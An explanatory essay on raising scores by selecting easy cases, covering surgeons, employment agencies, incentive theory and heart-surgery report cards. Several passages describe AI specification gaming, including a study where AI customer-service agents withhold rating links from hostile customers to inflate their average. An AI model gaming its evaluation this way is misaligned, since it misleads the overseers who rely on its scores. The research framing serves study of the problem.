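# Raising a score by selecting easy cases, in human institutions and in AI systems

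## What it means to raise a score by choosing the cases

Many institutions judge people and organisations by their average results, such as the share of a surgeon's patients who die, the marks of a school's pupils, or the share of a job-training agency's trainees who find work. Developers train and compare AI systems in much the same way, using the share of questions a system answers correctly or tasks it completes. Better work improves these averages, but so does having fewer hard cases. Economists call the preference for cases likely to end well "creaming", "cream-skimming" or "cherry-picking".

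Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients (all the figures are invented). Eighty have a 1% risk of dying in the operation, and twenty have a 10% risk. If he operates on everyone, he should expect 0.8 deaths in the larger group and 2 in the smaller, a death rate of 2.8%. If he turns away 15 of the high-risk patients, he should expect 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 deaths among the remaining 85, a rate of about 1.5%, even though his surgery is no better than before. To reach that rate with all 100 patients, he would have to prevent about 45% of the expected deaths.

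The 15 patients are still ill, however. If each faces a 25% risk of death without the operation, an average of 3.75 will die, compared with 1.5 if they had surgery. Expected deaths among the original 100 patients therefore rise from 2.8 to 5.05, while the surgeon's death rate falls by almost half.

A *system* here can be a person, an organisation or a machine. A *case* is one unit that a system handles and may be scored on, such as a patient, a pupil, a user or a test question. For AI systems, a case is also called an input. The *score* is the number by which others judge the system, usually an average of results over the cases that count. The *pool* is all the cases the system exists to serve, whether or not it took them on. *Coverage* is the share of the pool that the system handles and that counts in the score. The surgeon's pool is 100 patients, and his coverage has dropped from 100%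 to 85%. Anyone who sees his death rate but not his coverage cannot tell this improvement from a real one.

AI researchers use a broader term, *specification gaming*, for satisfying the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples, including a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack Lego bricks. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, had trained the arm by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Random movements almost never produce a finished stack, so the researchers also gave smaller rewards for partial progress, such as 0.25 for lifting the brick 3 cm off the table, compared with 1 for stacking it. While they were designing these partial rewards, one mistakenly measured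 the brick's position from the wrong point, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which flipping raises without any stacking. They blame the task specification and find no flaw in the learning algorithm.

The robot arm and the surgeon both satisfy a measure but miss its purpose. The arm gets a reward for a stack that doesn't exist, and anyone who looks at that one attempt can see that. The surgeon's record has no false entries, and every patient listed as a survivor did survive. The record is distorted by which patients were included in it, and an auditor can't detect that by checking the 85 files one by one.

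### Refusing, removing and neglecting

A system can get an easier caseload by refusing hard cases, removing them from the count, or taking them on but giving them less effort.

The surgeon selects his cases by refusing patients. He doesn't have to say no openly, since he can describe the operation as too dangerous or suggest a colleague across town. Refusing any patient whose risk is above his current average improves his mortality rate, because operating on that patient would push it up.

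He could also operate on all 100 and have the 15 recorded under a category that the published rate excludes. His rate is again 1.5%, and deaths in the pool stay at 2.8. The public sees the same misleading number, although all the patients get their operations. Any harm comes from decisions that others base on the number, such as a funder rewarding him for it.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which an AI model can take this second course. The model plays a customer-service agent for a software firm and is instructed to end every conversation by giving the customer a link to rate its performance. Another model plays the customers, some friendly and satisfied, others belligerent. If the agent withholds the link from belligerent customers, it has still served them, but their ratings don't count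 toward its average. The researchers measure gaming as the rate at which the model omits the link for belligerent customers minus the rate for friendly ones, with negative values set to zero.

This was one of eight settings, most of which had nothing to do with choosing cases. The researchers tested frontier models from the 2025 generation, and all of them gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings, though customer service was not among the three with the highest average rates. The difference in rates could also have an innocent explanation, since a model might drop the link because asking a furious customer for feedback seems tactless.

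Neglecting hard cases can raise a score that counts successes, if those cases would probably not have succeeded. It would not help the surgeon, because if he operated carelessly on his high-risk patients, more of them would die and his rate would get worse. Suppose an employment adviser has forty hours to give. Ten of her clients are likely to be in work within three months if each gets four hours of her time, while an eleventh needs all forty. If her agency counts placements, she will help the ten and give the eleventh an occasional phone call. The eleventh stays on the register, so coverage looks complete. Writers on employment programmes call this *parking*, which means keeping hard cases on the books while giving them little help.

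Placing ten people in jobs with the resources it would take to place one may be good management, depending on what the ten would have done without help. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) build on this point in *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, their analysis of job-training centres. In their model, a centre chooses how many people to train, which people, and how much to spend on each. It may also have ways to improve its measured performance without improving its actual performance. The programme's impact on a person is the difference between that person's outcome with training and without it. The performance standards that the three economists know of all reward the level of the outcome soon after training, and none rewards the impact. They define cream-skimming as choosing people by how much they will raise measured performance instead of by how much they can expect to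 benefit in the long run.

If all ten of the adviser's easy clients would have found work anyway, her forty hours added ten placements to her total but produced no additional jobs. Similarly, the surgeon's operation lowers a high-risk patient's chance of dying from 25% to 10%, a reduction of 15 percentage points. For a low-risk patient, it might lower the chance from 3% to 1%, a reduction of 2 points. The high-risk patient is more likely to hurt the surgeon's score but benefits more from the operation. If the people with the best outcomes also gain the most from a service, choosing by outcome selects the same people as choosing by benefit.

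### Selection that nobody intends

The surgeon in the example selects easier cases on purpose. A caseload can also become easier unintentionally, when the people or organisations being scored compete with each other or when a procedure filters cases automatically.

Suppose ten surgeons are equally skilled and scrupulous, and take every patient sent to them. Some work in districts where the patients are younger and fitter. The hospital board renews the contracts of the surgeons with the lowest death rates. After a few rounds, most of the remaining surgeons are from the healthier districts, though nobody has refused a patient. Newcomers who want to keep their jobs will look for work in those districts or copy the referral habits they see there.

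Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, describe how this mechanism works in research laboratories. Natural selection needs only variation, consequences of that variation for survival or reproduction, and some inheritance. Laboratories differ in their methods, researchers whose methods yield many publications win jobs and grants, and students take over the habits of successful supervisors. In their computer model, methods deteriorate as selection favours output, even though no researcher cheats. The paper is about methods, but these include the choice of which cases to report, since journals prefer positive results and researchers sometimes leave failed hypotheses unreported.

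Smaldino and McElreath's evidence from real science is weaker than their model. Across 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011, the average probability of detecting a small effect that really exists was only 0.24, and it did not rise over the period, although methodologists had called for improvement throughout. That fits the model, but it fits equally well with another explanation they also list, that researchers understand the incentives and act on them. They have shown that competition alone could produce the pattern, but how much of the real pattern it did produce remains open.

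A procedure can also filter out hard cases without anyone intending it. A hospital might phone its patients after thirty days to ask how they are, using software that discards every record with no answer. Patients who are dead or too ill to answer drop out, and the average improves, even though the programmer only wanted a tidy database. Something similar happens in *rejection sampling*, where AI developers generate several answers to each problem and train a model only on the correct ones. Problems that the model never solves contribute nothing to the training.

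John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that any imperfect measure comes under pressure to diverge from its goal once it is used to reward or select. They call this *proxy failure*, stress that the divergence is often only partial, and argue that it requires neither intention nor awareness. They put "gamed" in quotation marks even when describing people, because a person who responds to an incentive may simply be acting rationally.

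In ordinary speech, only the surgeon who means to improve his figures is gaming them. The surgeon in the healthy district and the hospital with the telephone rule are not gaming theirs, although their scores also overstate how well they would serve an average pool of patients. This matters in practice because the threat of punishment may deter a surgeon who refuses patients, but it won't change a software rule that nobody has noticed.

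It is harder to tell whether an AI model is selecting cases in order to raise its score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave the model's intention out of their definition of specification gaming. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. They compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the rate of gaming was 32% to 170% higher afterwards. For the leading commercial models, they could not determine how much of the gaming came from tricks rewarded in training and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training instils. A model that withholds a rating link may therefore be pursuing a high rating or following a habit left by earlier selection, and its behaviour in the test looks the same either way.

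### When choosing cases is legitimate

Doctors often have good reason to turn a patient away. Under American Medical Association ethical guidance (2022), doctors may decline to provide care that is beyond their competence, isn't medically indicated, or can't reasonably be expected to achieve the intended benefit. They may also decline if they lack the resources to treat someone safely. They may never discriminate against a class of patients when deciding whom to treat.

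The surgeon's 15 refusals could fall under any of these headings. Whether the surgeon was right to refuse depends on what happens to those 15 patients, as a few more invented figures illustrate.

| What happens to the 15 patients | Their risk of death | Expected deaths among all 100 | The surgeon's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He operates on them | 10% | 2.8 | 2.8% |
| They go without an operation they needed | 25% | 5.05 | 1.5% |
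| They go without an operation that was more dangerous than their illness | 4% | 1.9 | 1.5% |
| A specialist operates on them | 5% | 2.05 | 1.5% |

The surgeon's rate is the same in all three versions of the refusal. In one of them he has cost lives; in the other two he has done his patients a service, by declining a harmful operation or by sending them to someone better at it. The score cannot separate these situations, and the total for the pool can. (The specialist, meanwhile, has a death rate of 5% on these patients, the worst figure in the example, for work that saved lives.)

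Triage, the sorting of patients when there is not enough treatment for everyone, passes the same test when it sends treatment to those who gain most from it. Suppose the operating theatre has room for only 85 of the 100 patients. If the surgeon leaves out 15 low-risk patients, who each have a 3% risk of dying untreated, his death rate goes up to 3.1%, and 3.1 deaths are expected among all 100. If he leaves out 15 high-risk patients instead, his death rate is again 1.5%, and 5.05 deaths are expected. A surgeon who follows his score will leave out the high-risk patients, even though more people are expected to die.

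Evidence that a provider selects cases does not prove that the pool is worse off. *Cream-skimming, parking and other intended and unintended effects of high-powered, performance-based contracts* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013) found that Dutch firms paid to find jobs for unemployed and disabled people did cream-skim, but that this made little difference to the programme's results. Selection can also occur alongside a benefit. *The Effects of Report Cards on Health Care Providers* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) found that public report cards on heart surgery in two American states led providers to select patients but also matched patients with hospitals better. On balance, health outcomes got worse.

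The test is hard to apply because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and caseworkers seem to know little about that. Heckman and colleagues cite work by Bell and Orr on an American training programme for welfare recipients, and by Lechner and Smith on Swiss employment offices, in which caseworkers were poor at predicting who would benefit. An agency that wants to select people by benefit therefore has to guess. Creaming is much easier, because the agency can use information associated with good outcomes, such as a person's work history, from the application form.

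Someone also has to decide who belongs in the pool. If the surgeon's hospital was set up only for routine operations, he did not refuse the 15 patients, because they were never in his pool, and whoever plans the region's hospitals must decide who should treat them. A policy that lowers total deaths can also still shut out one group of patients, which the medical association's rule against discrimination forbids regardless of the total.

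## Why a scored agent gains by avoiding hard cases

### The acceptance rule

Sort the cases in a pool into types. For each type x, p(x) is its share of the pool, a(x) is the share of those cases that the agent accepts, and s(x) is the agent's success rate with them. If every accepted case counts, the score is

S = Σ a(x)p(x)s(x) / Σ a(x)p(x)

The numerator adds up the successes. The denominator adds up the accepted cases, so it equals coverage. If the agent accepts slightly more cases of type x, the numerator grows in proportion to p(x)s(x) and the denominator in proportion to p(x). The quotient rule then gives the effect on the score:

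∂S/∂a(x) = p(x)[s(x) − S] / Σ a(x)p(x)

Only the term in square brackets can be negative, so accepting more cases of a type raises the score only if s(x) is higher than S, the agent's own current average. An excellent surgeon and a poor one therefore both gain by refusing the patients they are least likely to treat successfully. This gain doesn't depend on how much those patients would benefit from the operation.

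Each refusal also changes the average. Suppose a surgeon's 100 patients fall into three groups (the figures here and below are invented unless a source is named): 50 with a 1% risk of death, 30 with a 3% risk and 20 with a 10% risk. If he operates on everyone, his expected death rate is 3.4%, and the middle group lowers it slightly. If he turns away the 10% group, his rate falls to 1.75%, and the middle group now raises it, although those patients are no sicker than before. If he turns them away too, his rate is 1% and his coverage is 50%. With more groups, the same process continues until only the easiest remains. His expected rate is then 1% whether he operates on fifty patients or five, so taking more would not improve his score.

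Trial and error also leads an agent to avoid hard cases if the agent makes small changes in whom it accepts and keeps those that are followed by a better score.

The derivation assumes that the score is an average, since accepting another case never lowers a count of successes. It also assumes that the agent can tell the types apart in advance and is free to refuse. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used the condition about freedom to refuse in *Is More Information Better?*, the study of heart-surgery report cards mentioned earlier. These report cards published death rates by hospital or surgeon for bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Most bypass operations are not emergencies, so a surgeon has time to decline. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients who survive long enough to reach a hospital almost always stay at the first one they reach. The economists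 therefore assumed that report cards could change which patients had bypass surgery but not which patients hospitals admitted with heart attacks.

### What keeps agents from refusing

Surgeons do operate on very sick patients, so something must work against the rule. One candidate is payment for volume. Let n be the number of patients the surgeon accepts, m his earnings from each operation after costs, and v the value to him of a rise in his score from 0 to 1. Refusing one patient of type x raises his score by about [S − s(x)]/n. That is worth v[S − s(x)]/n to him, and it costs him m. He therefore gains by accepting the patient if

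s(x) > S − mn/v

The fee puts the cut-off mn/v below his average. In the simpler pool from the previous section, 80 patients have a 1% risk and 20 have a 10% risk, so 97.2% survive if he operates on all of them. If each percentage point of survival brings him $20,000 in new business, v is $2 million. If he earns $1,000 per operation, his cut-off is 92.2%, and the high-risk patients, with their 90% chance of survival, fall below it. If he earns $2,000, the cut-off is 87.2% and he does best to accept everyone.

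At a fee of $1,600 the cut-off is 89.2%, so refusing a single high-risk patient would lose him money. But refusing all twenty would be profitable, because he would give up $32,000 in fees and gain 1.8 percentage points of survival, worth $36,000. Each refusal raises his average and leaves fewer patients in it, so the next refusal raises it by more. The first refusal is worth about $1,450 to him and the twentieth about $2,200. An agent in this position gains little by turning away an occasional patient but can gain by refusing a whole group, and a small cut in the fee may be enough to make that profitable.

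The example assumes that every operation earns the same amount. If sicker patients take longer or cost more to treat, m is lower for them, and the fee does least to protect the patients who are most likely to be turned away because of the score.

Refusing patients also takes work. *Creaming and Dumping* (Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel, 2014) models a public health system that buys operations from private clinics to shorten its waiting lists. A salaried doctor in a public hospital can lighten her caseload by bending the booking rules or steering severely ill patients towards the private clinics, but in the model she does this only if an hour spent on selection saves her more than an hour of treatment. Doctors who also have a private practice want to move the mildest public patients into their own clinics, but only once private work makes up enough of their time. The two kinds of selection push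 the average severity of the patients left in the public hospital in opposite directions. That average can rise, fall or stay the same, so a steady average doesn't prove that nobody is selecting.

A duty to accept every case would stop agents from avoiding hard ones if someone could enforce it. Gandhi (2018) studied admissions to nursing homes in California, where anti-discrimination laws apply. He compared whom the same home admitted when it had more or fewer occupied beds, which helped him separate the home's choices from residents' preferences. He found strong evidence that homes selected whom to admit, and this most affected people who were likely to stay a long time and were eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In his simulations, enforcing a ban on selection gave these people better access but crowded some short-stay patients out of the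 homes they preferred. These homes selected residents for reasons other than a published score, but a scored agent can evade a duty to accept in the same ways. Socha-Dietrich and Zweifel mention providers who claim to lack the facilities for severe cases, or whose staff persuade unprofitable patients to look elsewhere.

Professional ethics can restrain a surgeon more than the fee does. At $1,000 per operation, the surgeon who refuses all twenty high-risk patients comes out $16,000 ahead. If those patients then go without surgery, their risk of death rises from 10% to 25%, which means three more expected deaths. Few surgeons would accept about $5,300 for each death, so at these stakes the theory predicts that he will not refuse them. The prediction changes if a bad score could end his career, which makes v far larger, or if he believes a colleague will operate on the patients just as well,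 since refusing them then seems harmless. A surgeon whose score is well above any level that matters to him has a v close to zero and no reason to refuse anyone.

### Selecting on what is missing from the record

Those who publish scores usually try to correct them for difficulty. New York's report cards listed each surgeon's actual death rate beside an expected rate, as Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, describes. Let e(x) be the success rate that a formula predicts for a case from its recorded features, such as age and diagnosis. A simple adjusted score is the average difference between actual and predicted success:

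R = Σ a(x)p(x)[s(x) − e(x)] / Σ a(x)p(x)

The derivation is the same as before, with s(x) − e(x) in place of s(x). Accepting more of a type raises R only if s(x) − e(x) is greater than R. A patient's risk no longer matters in itself. The agent now gains from patients who are easier than their records suggest. (A ratio of actual to expected deaths leads to a similar rule, in which a type of patient helps if its own ratio is below the surgeon's current one.)

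If the formula used everything the surgeon can see, and he was as skilled as the average surgeon, each patient's expected result would match the formula's prediction and he would gain nothing by selecting patients. Dranove and colleagues set out three reasons why sceptics doubt that this holds in practice: surgeons know things that the formula leaves out, some surgeons are worse than average, and a patient can do badly by chance even when the prediction is correct.

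Doctors who examine a patient usually know more than any database contains. Dranove and colleagues point out that a record may correctly state that a patient has diabetes without showing how severe or complicated it is. Suppose the formula gives all twenty high-risk patients a 10% risk of death, but the surgeon can see that ten of them face a 6% risk and the other ten 14%. If he turns away the ten at 14%, he should expect 1.4 deaths among his remaining 90 patients, while the formula predicts 1.8. He would appear to lose 22% fewer patients than an average surgeon would, even though his skill hasn't changed.

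His adjusted score is now above zero, so the 80 low-risk patients, who do exactly as well as predicted, pull it down. If he kept selecting patients to raise his score, he would eventually operate only on the ten who look very sick on paper but aren't. Selection of this kind is hard to detect because the patients he refuses have the same recorded characteristics as those he accepts. It should not occur where the doctor's extra information is poor or does little to predict who will survive.

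Weak surgeons may have a reason to avoid sick patients even if the record is complete. Dranove and colleagues suppose that skill makes more difference to very sick patients than to healthier ones. They call the evidence for this circumstantial. It includes a finding by Capps and others that sick patients spend more and travel further to reach good providers, presumably because they have more to gain. The table shows how three surgeons might compare.

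| Surgeon | Death rate, low-risk patients | Death rate, high-risk patients | Death rate, 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9% | 7% | 2.12% |
| Average | 1.0% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Weak | 1.1% | 13% | 3.48% |

With a normal caseload, the weak surgeon's death rate is 0.68 percentage points above the expected rate. If he treats only the 80 low-risk patients, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points. Among those patients, he would expect 0.88 deaths and the strong surgeon 0.72, a difference too small to detect in a single year. Under the acceptance rule, the strong surgeon should do the opposite and favor high-risk patients, because his death rate is 3 points below the expected rate for them and only 0.1 points below it for the rest.

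This kind of selection reduces expected deaths among the weak surgeon's twenty high-risk patients from 2.6 to 1.4 if they move to the strong surgeon. The incentive to avoid high-risk patients disappears if a surgeon's skill makes no more difference to them than to low-risk patients.

The effect also depends on whose results the score covers. Zhang points out that a hospital with a single score for all its surgeons has a reason to give the riskiest patients to its best ones. Suppose the strong and weak surgeons work in the same hospital and each has a normal caseload, giving the hospital a death rate of 2.8%. If the strong surgeon takes all 40 high-risk patients and 60 of the low-risk ones, and the weak surgeon takes the remaining 100, the rate drops to about 2.2% without any patient being turned away. Scoring each surgeon separately may undermine this arrangement if the best surgeons resist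 taking the hardest patients to protect their own scores. It may also reinforce the arrangement, since the weaker surgeons are glad to give those patients up. Zhang concludes that one can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger.

A surgeon might avoid sicker patients just for fear of bad luck, because even a formula that is correct on average can't predict which patients will die. If a patient's risk of death is q, the variance of the outcome is q(1 − q), which is 0.0099 at a 1% risk and about nine times as much, 0.09, at a 10% risk. New York listed surgeons who had performed at least 200 bypass operations in three years. For a surgeon with 200 patients, the standard deviation of the death rate due to chance alone is 0.7 percentage points if every patient has a 1% risk, and 2.1 points if every patient has a 10% risk.

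The uncertainty of high-risk patients' outcomes deters a surgeon only if bad luck hurts him more than equally good luck helps him. Dranove and colleagues think it does, since a few unexpected deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a published ranking and ruin his reputation. New York's rules had a similar imbalance. The state could review surgeons whose adjusted death rates were far above average and ask them to stop operating for a time, and Zhang describes no comparable reward for unusually good results. If a scheme gave a large prize to the top surgeon and ignored everyone else, the uncertainty would make high-risk patients attractive. The variance is also highest at a 50% risk of death, so the outcome is less uncertain for a patient with a 95% risk than for one with a 50% risk.

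The three arguments predict selection by different surgeons. Private knowledge gives every surgeon a reason to select easy cases, while the wish to hide poor skill affects only the weaker ones. Fear of chance should be greatest among surgeons with few patients, because their averages vary the most, and small numbers also make poor skill easier to hide. Researchers who find selection therefore need to identify which surgeons are selecting before they can explain why.

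### Moving effort between cases

An agent that has to accept every case still decides how much effort to give each one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give a general theory of this choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer wants several tasks done but can measure only some of the results, and pays the worker a fixed wage plus a commission on those. The commission makes the worker work harder, but it also directs attention toward the measured tasks. Their main example is the argument over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

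Let a teacher put effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test measures imperfectly, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. If she does some of both, the best commission on the test result is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ are second derivatives of the teacher's personal cost of effort, and C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes work on the other more burdensome. The denominator contains the older argument for weak incentives, that the commission should be smaller if the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). The new argument is in the numerator. For each extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher withdraws C₁₂/C₂₂ units from higher-order thinking, and the employer must subtract the value of that lost effort. If the loss is greater than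 B₁, the best commission is negative. If work on one task makes the other less burdensome, C₁₂ is negative, so the commission should be larger than it would otherwise be, and the theory gives no reason to expect the teacher to neglect higher-order thinking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in one case the best contract pays no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is. The proof assumes that the builder can shift his attention freely between speed and care, and that the job is worthless if he takes no care. Any bonus for speed then draws all his attention away from care. The proof also depends on the builder being willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. At a fixed price, he has no preference about how to divide those hours, so he can follow the homeowner's wishes.

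Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this theory of tasks also applies to cases. An agent who meets different situations and chooses how hard to work in each is mathematically the same as an agent with several tasks. Helping easy clients and helping hard clients can therefore count as two tasks. A commission on placements draws the employment adviser in the previous section away from the hard client, however much her agency values finding that client a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit Baker with the closely related result that an employer who can't tell the situations apart does best to weaken the incentive.

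Their evidence is about how strong incentives are. It bears only indirectly on the choice of cases, because none of their examples shows workers moving effort from hard cases to easy ones. The operator of a franchised fast-food restaurant keeps at least 90% of its sales revenue after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. That fits the theory, because the franchisee also owns the restaurant's future value and has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on commission might neglect it. They also give another possible reason why home-building contracts seldom reward punctuality, which is that customers keep changing the design.

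*Creaming, Skimping and Dumping* (Ellis 1998) models both how much service healthcare providers give and which patients they refuse. Two providers compete for patients who differ in severity, and each decides how much service to give at each level of severity. Ellis uses "creaming" more narrowly than most writers, to mean giving mild, low-cost patients more service than they should have. "Skimping" means giving severe patients too little, and "dumping" means avoiding them outright. If an insurer reimburses whatever the treatment costs, the providers oversupply everyone. If it pays a fixed sum per patient in advance, they oversupply mild patients, who are profitable, and skimp on severe ones, who cause a loss. A provider can in this way attract mild patients and deter severe ones without refusing anybody, if patients notice the level of service and can go elsewhere.

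A provider paid a fixed fee per patient gains from treating anyone whose expected cost is below the fee, and turning patients away does not change that cut-off. If the provider is instead judged on its average score, the cut-off is the average itself, which rises each time the provider refuses a patient likely to score below it. A fixed fee works more like an average score if the insurer resets it every year to the average cost of the patients treated, because avoiding expensive patients then lowers the next fee and makes more patients unprofitable.

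Another difference is that neglect would hurt the score of a surgeon judged on survival, while a hospital paid a fixed amount for each patient saves money by skimping on care, unless concern for its reputation or its patients prevents it. Ellis's model predicts that whenever a hospital paid this way turns severe patients away, it also gives too little care to the patients it admits.

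## Turning patients away: heart surgery after public report cards

In December 1990 New York's Department of Health published the death rates of the state's hospitals for bypass surgery, both raw and adjusted for how ill the patients were. Rates for individual surgeons followed within about two years, and Pennsylvania published adjusted rates for hospitals and surgeons from November 1992. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) traces the New York scheme to the state's health commissioner, David Axelrod, who was concerned about high death rates at some hospitals. Officials and researchers built a clinical registry to supply the data for the adjustment.

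Hannan and colleagues found that New York's risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. It fell among the best, middling and worst performers alike. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, count the study among the most influential in the field.

Better surgery could explain this. So could surgeons refusing patients who were sicker than their records suggested, or hospitals recording more of their patients' illnesses, which raises the number of deaths the formula expects. A study restricted to people who had the operation has trouble telling these apart, because it leaves out anyone whom a surgeon turned away. (Some of the fall may also predate the report cards, since the first one appeared almost two years into the period.)

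### Counting the patients nobody operated on

Dranove and colleagues studied heart-attack patients because surgeons could not choose who was in that group. They used claims records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to follow almost every elderly patient admitted to hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people. They also followed the 968,000 elderly patients who had bypass surgery, with or without a heart attack. To separate the effect of report cards from national trends, they subtracted the change in other states from the change in New York and Pennsylvania.

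They measured how ill a patient had been by the cost of her hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this cost fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two states, from $4,850 to $4,511, and barely changed for those elsewhere. For heart-attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. So bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients as a whole did not. In the full statistical model, the relative fall in bypass patients' severity of illness was between 3.7% and 5.3%.

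The fall came from non-teaching hospitals, whose bypass patients had about 17% lower prior costs relative to other states. In teaching hospitals, which the economists used as a stand-in for high quality, severity stayed roughly level and heart-attack patients became sicker. One would expect this if weaker surgeons avoid sick patients, who then go to stronger surgeons.

Dranove and colleagues then compared what happened to patients in the year after a heart attack. About 29% of them had been in hospital during the year before the attack, and these are the sicker patients in the table. The figures come in pairs, one calculated as if New York's reports began to matter in 1991 and the other as if they began to matter in 1993.

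| Effect of report cards on heart-attack patients, in percentage points | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 or +1.4 | +0.2 or −0.1 |
| Had angioplasty | −1.7 or −1.0 (could be chance) | −1.5 or −1.7 |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.2 or −0.1 (could be chance) | +0.4 |
| Died | +0.4 or +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.4 (could be chance) or +0.8 |

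About 13% of heart-attack patients had a bypass within a year, and report cards raised that share by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on the version of the analysis. All the extra operations went to healthier patients, who gained little from them, while sicker patients did worse. Average hospital spending in the year after the attack rose by about 4%. The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on heart failure, since only one version shows a clear increase in deaths among sicker patients.

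If the economists had looked only at people who had a bypass, they would have reached the opposite conclusion. In the same states and years, those patients' chance of dying within a year fell by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points relative to other states, similar to what earlier researchers had found in New York. Dranove and colleagues attribute that fall to the change in who had the operation.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

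Among sicker patients, the angioplasty rate was about 1.6 percentage points lower and the bypass rate was almost unchanged, yet the rate of readmission for heart failure was 2.1 points higher. Even if every lost angioplasty had caused a readmission, that would not explain the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues point to delays, because fewer patients had any of these procedures within a day of arriving, and to other changes in practice that claims records don't show. They may be right, but their evidence for the harm is stronger than their evidence for its cause.

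Their method assumes that nothing else was changing the care of heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania at the time. That may not hold, because New York began reporting after its commissioner decided some death rates were too high, and the state may have acted on that worry in other ways. The economists therefore reran the analysis comparing the two states with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, and in a separate check allowed the two reporting states a steady trend of their own. In both checks, the extra bypasses still went to healthier patients and sicker patients still had more heart failure, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. With the separate trend, the fall in angioplasty among sicker patients also disappeared. Their readmissions for heart failure were still about 1.6 points higher, so lost operations can't explain the harm in that version.

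The method also assumes that heart-attack patients are the right group to study and that report cards did not change who was in it. Dranove and colleagues found no unusual trend in the number of heart attacks among older people in the two states. But in one of their two hospital-level estimates, heart-attack patients in those states became about 3% more costly, and so presumably sicker, relative to patients in other states. Sicker patients could worsen outcomes without any selection by surgeons, though the simple averages show no such difference in cost.

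A larger limitation is that only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had come in with a heart attack. The rest mostly had planned operations, and if surgery improved for them, data on heart-attack patients would not show it. The study is therefore good evidence that report cards shifted operations towards healthier patients, but weaker evidence that bypass surgery itself got no better.

Shahian and colleagues note that several researchers have criticised the use of past hospital costs to measure severity. The measure is crude, since about 70% of heart-attack patients had no hospital costs in the previous year. But surgeons and hospitals can't use it to make a patient look sicker by ticking more boxes on a report-card form, as they can with a clinical registry.

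Dranove and colleagues claim only short-run effects. Their data cover at most the first four years of reporting, when most of the same surgeons were still at work and their skills had changed little. In the longer run, less skilled surgeons might leave and others might improve.

Some evidence suggests that poor surgeons did stop operating. According to the medical news service MDedge, a study of 168 New York surgeons found that 20% of the quarter with the highest risk-adjusted death rates stopped doing bypasses after the report card appeared, compared with 5% of the rest. If their patients went to better surgeons rather than going without surgery, patients as a group benefited, and the Medicare comparison may have ended too early to capture much of that benefit.

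### What doctors say about refusing patients

*Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) reports a 1995 survey of a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons. Among the surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon willing to operate on such patients. Dranove and colleagues describe the 63% as accepting only healthier candidates, which is a bigger change than the surgeons reported.

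In a survey by Burack and colleagues, summarised by Shahian and colleagues, 67% of New York heart surgeons reported refusing at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year because of the possible effect on their ratings. Surgeons with less than ten years in practice or fewer than 100 cases a year were more likely to have refused a patient. This fits the argument that chance affects a surgeon's score more when case numbers are small, which makes sick patients a greater threat to the score. The surgeons were more willing to operate on a patient with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, than on an equally risky bypass patient. New York did not publish results for the aortic operation, so the difference is hard to explain by general caution about risk.

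Angioplasty doctors gave similar answers. New York has collected and published their patients' death rates since 1994. For *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making by physicians*, Narins and colleagues (2005) sent an anonymous questionnaire to the doctors named in the reports. According to Shahian and colleagues, 79% of respondents felt that the reports influenced whether they offered angioplasty to high-risk patients, and 83% thought that some patients who might benefit would go without it.

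These answers reflect badly on the doctors who gave them, which gives them some weight. But the doctors also disliked the report cards, and 79% of the Pennsylvania respondents complained of inadequate risk adjustment, so they had a reason to stress the damage. The percentages also count doctors, not patients. Burack's 67% includes surgeons who refused even one patient, so the share of patients refused could be much smaller.

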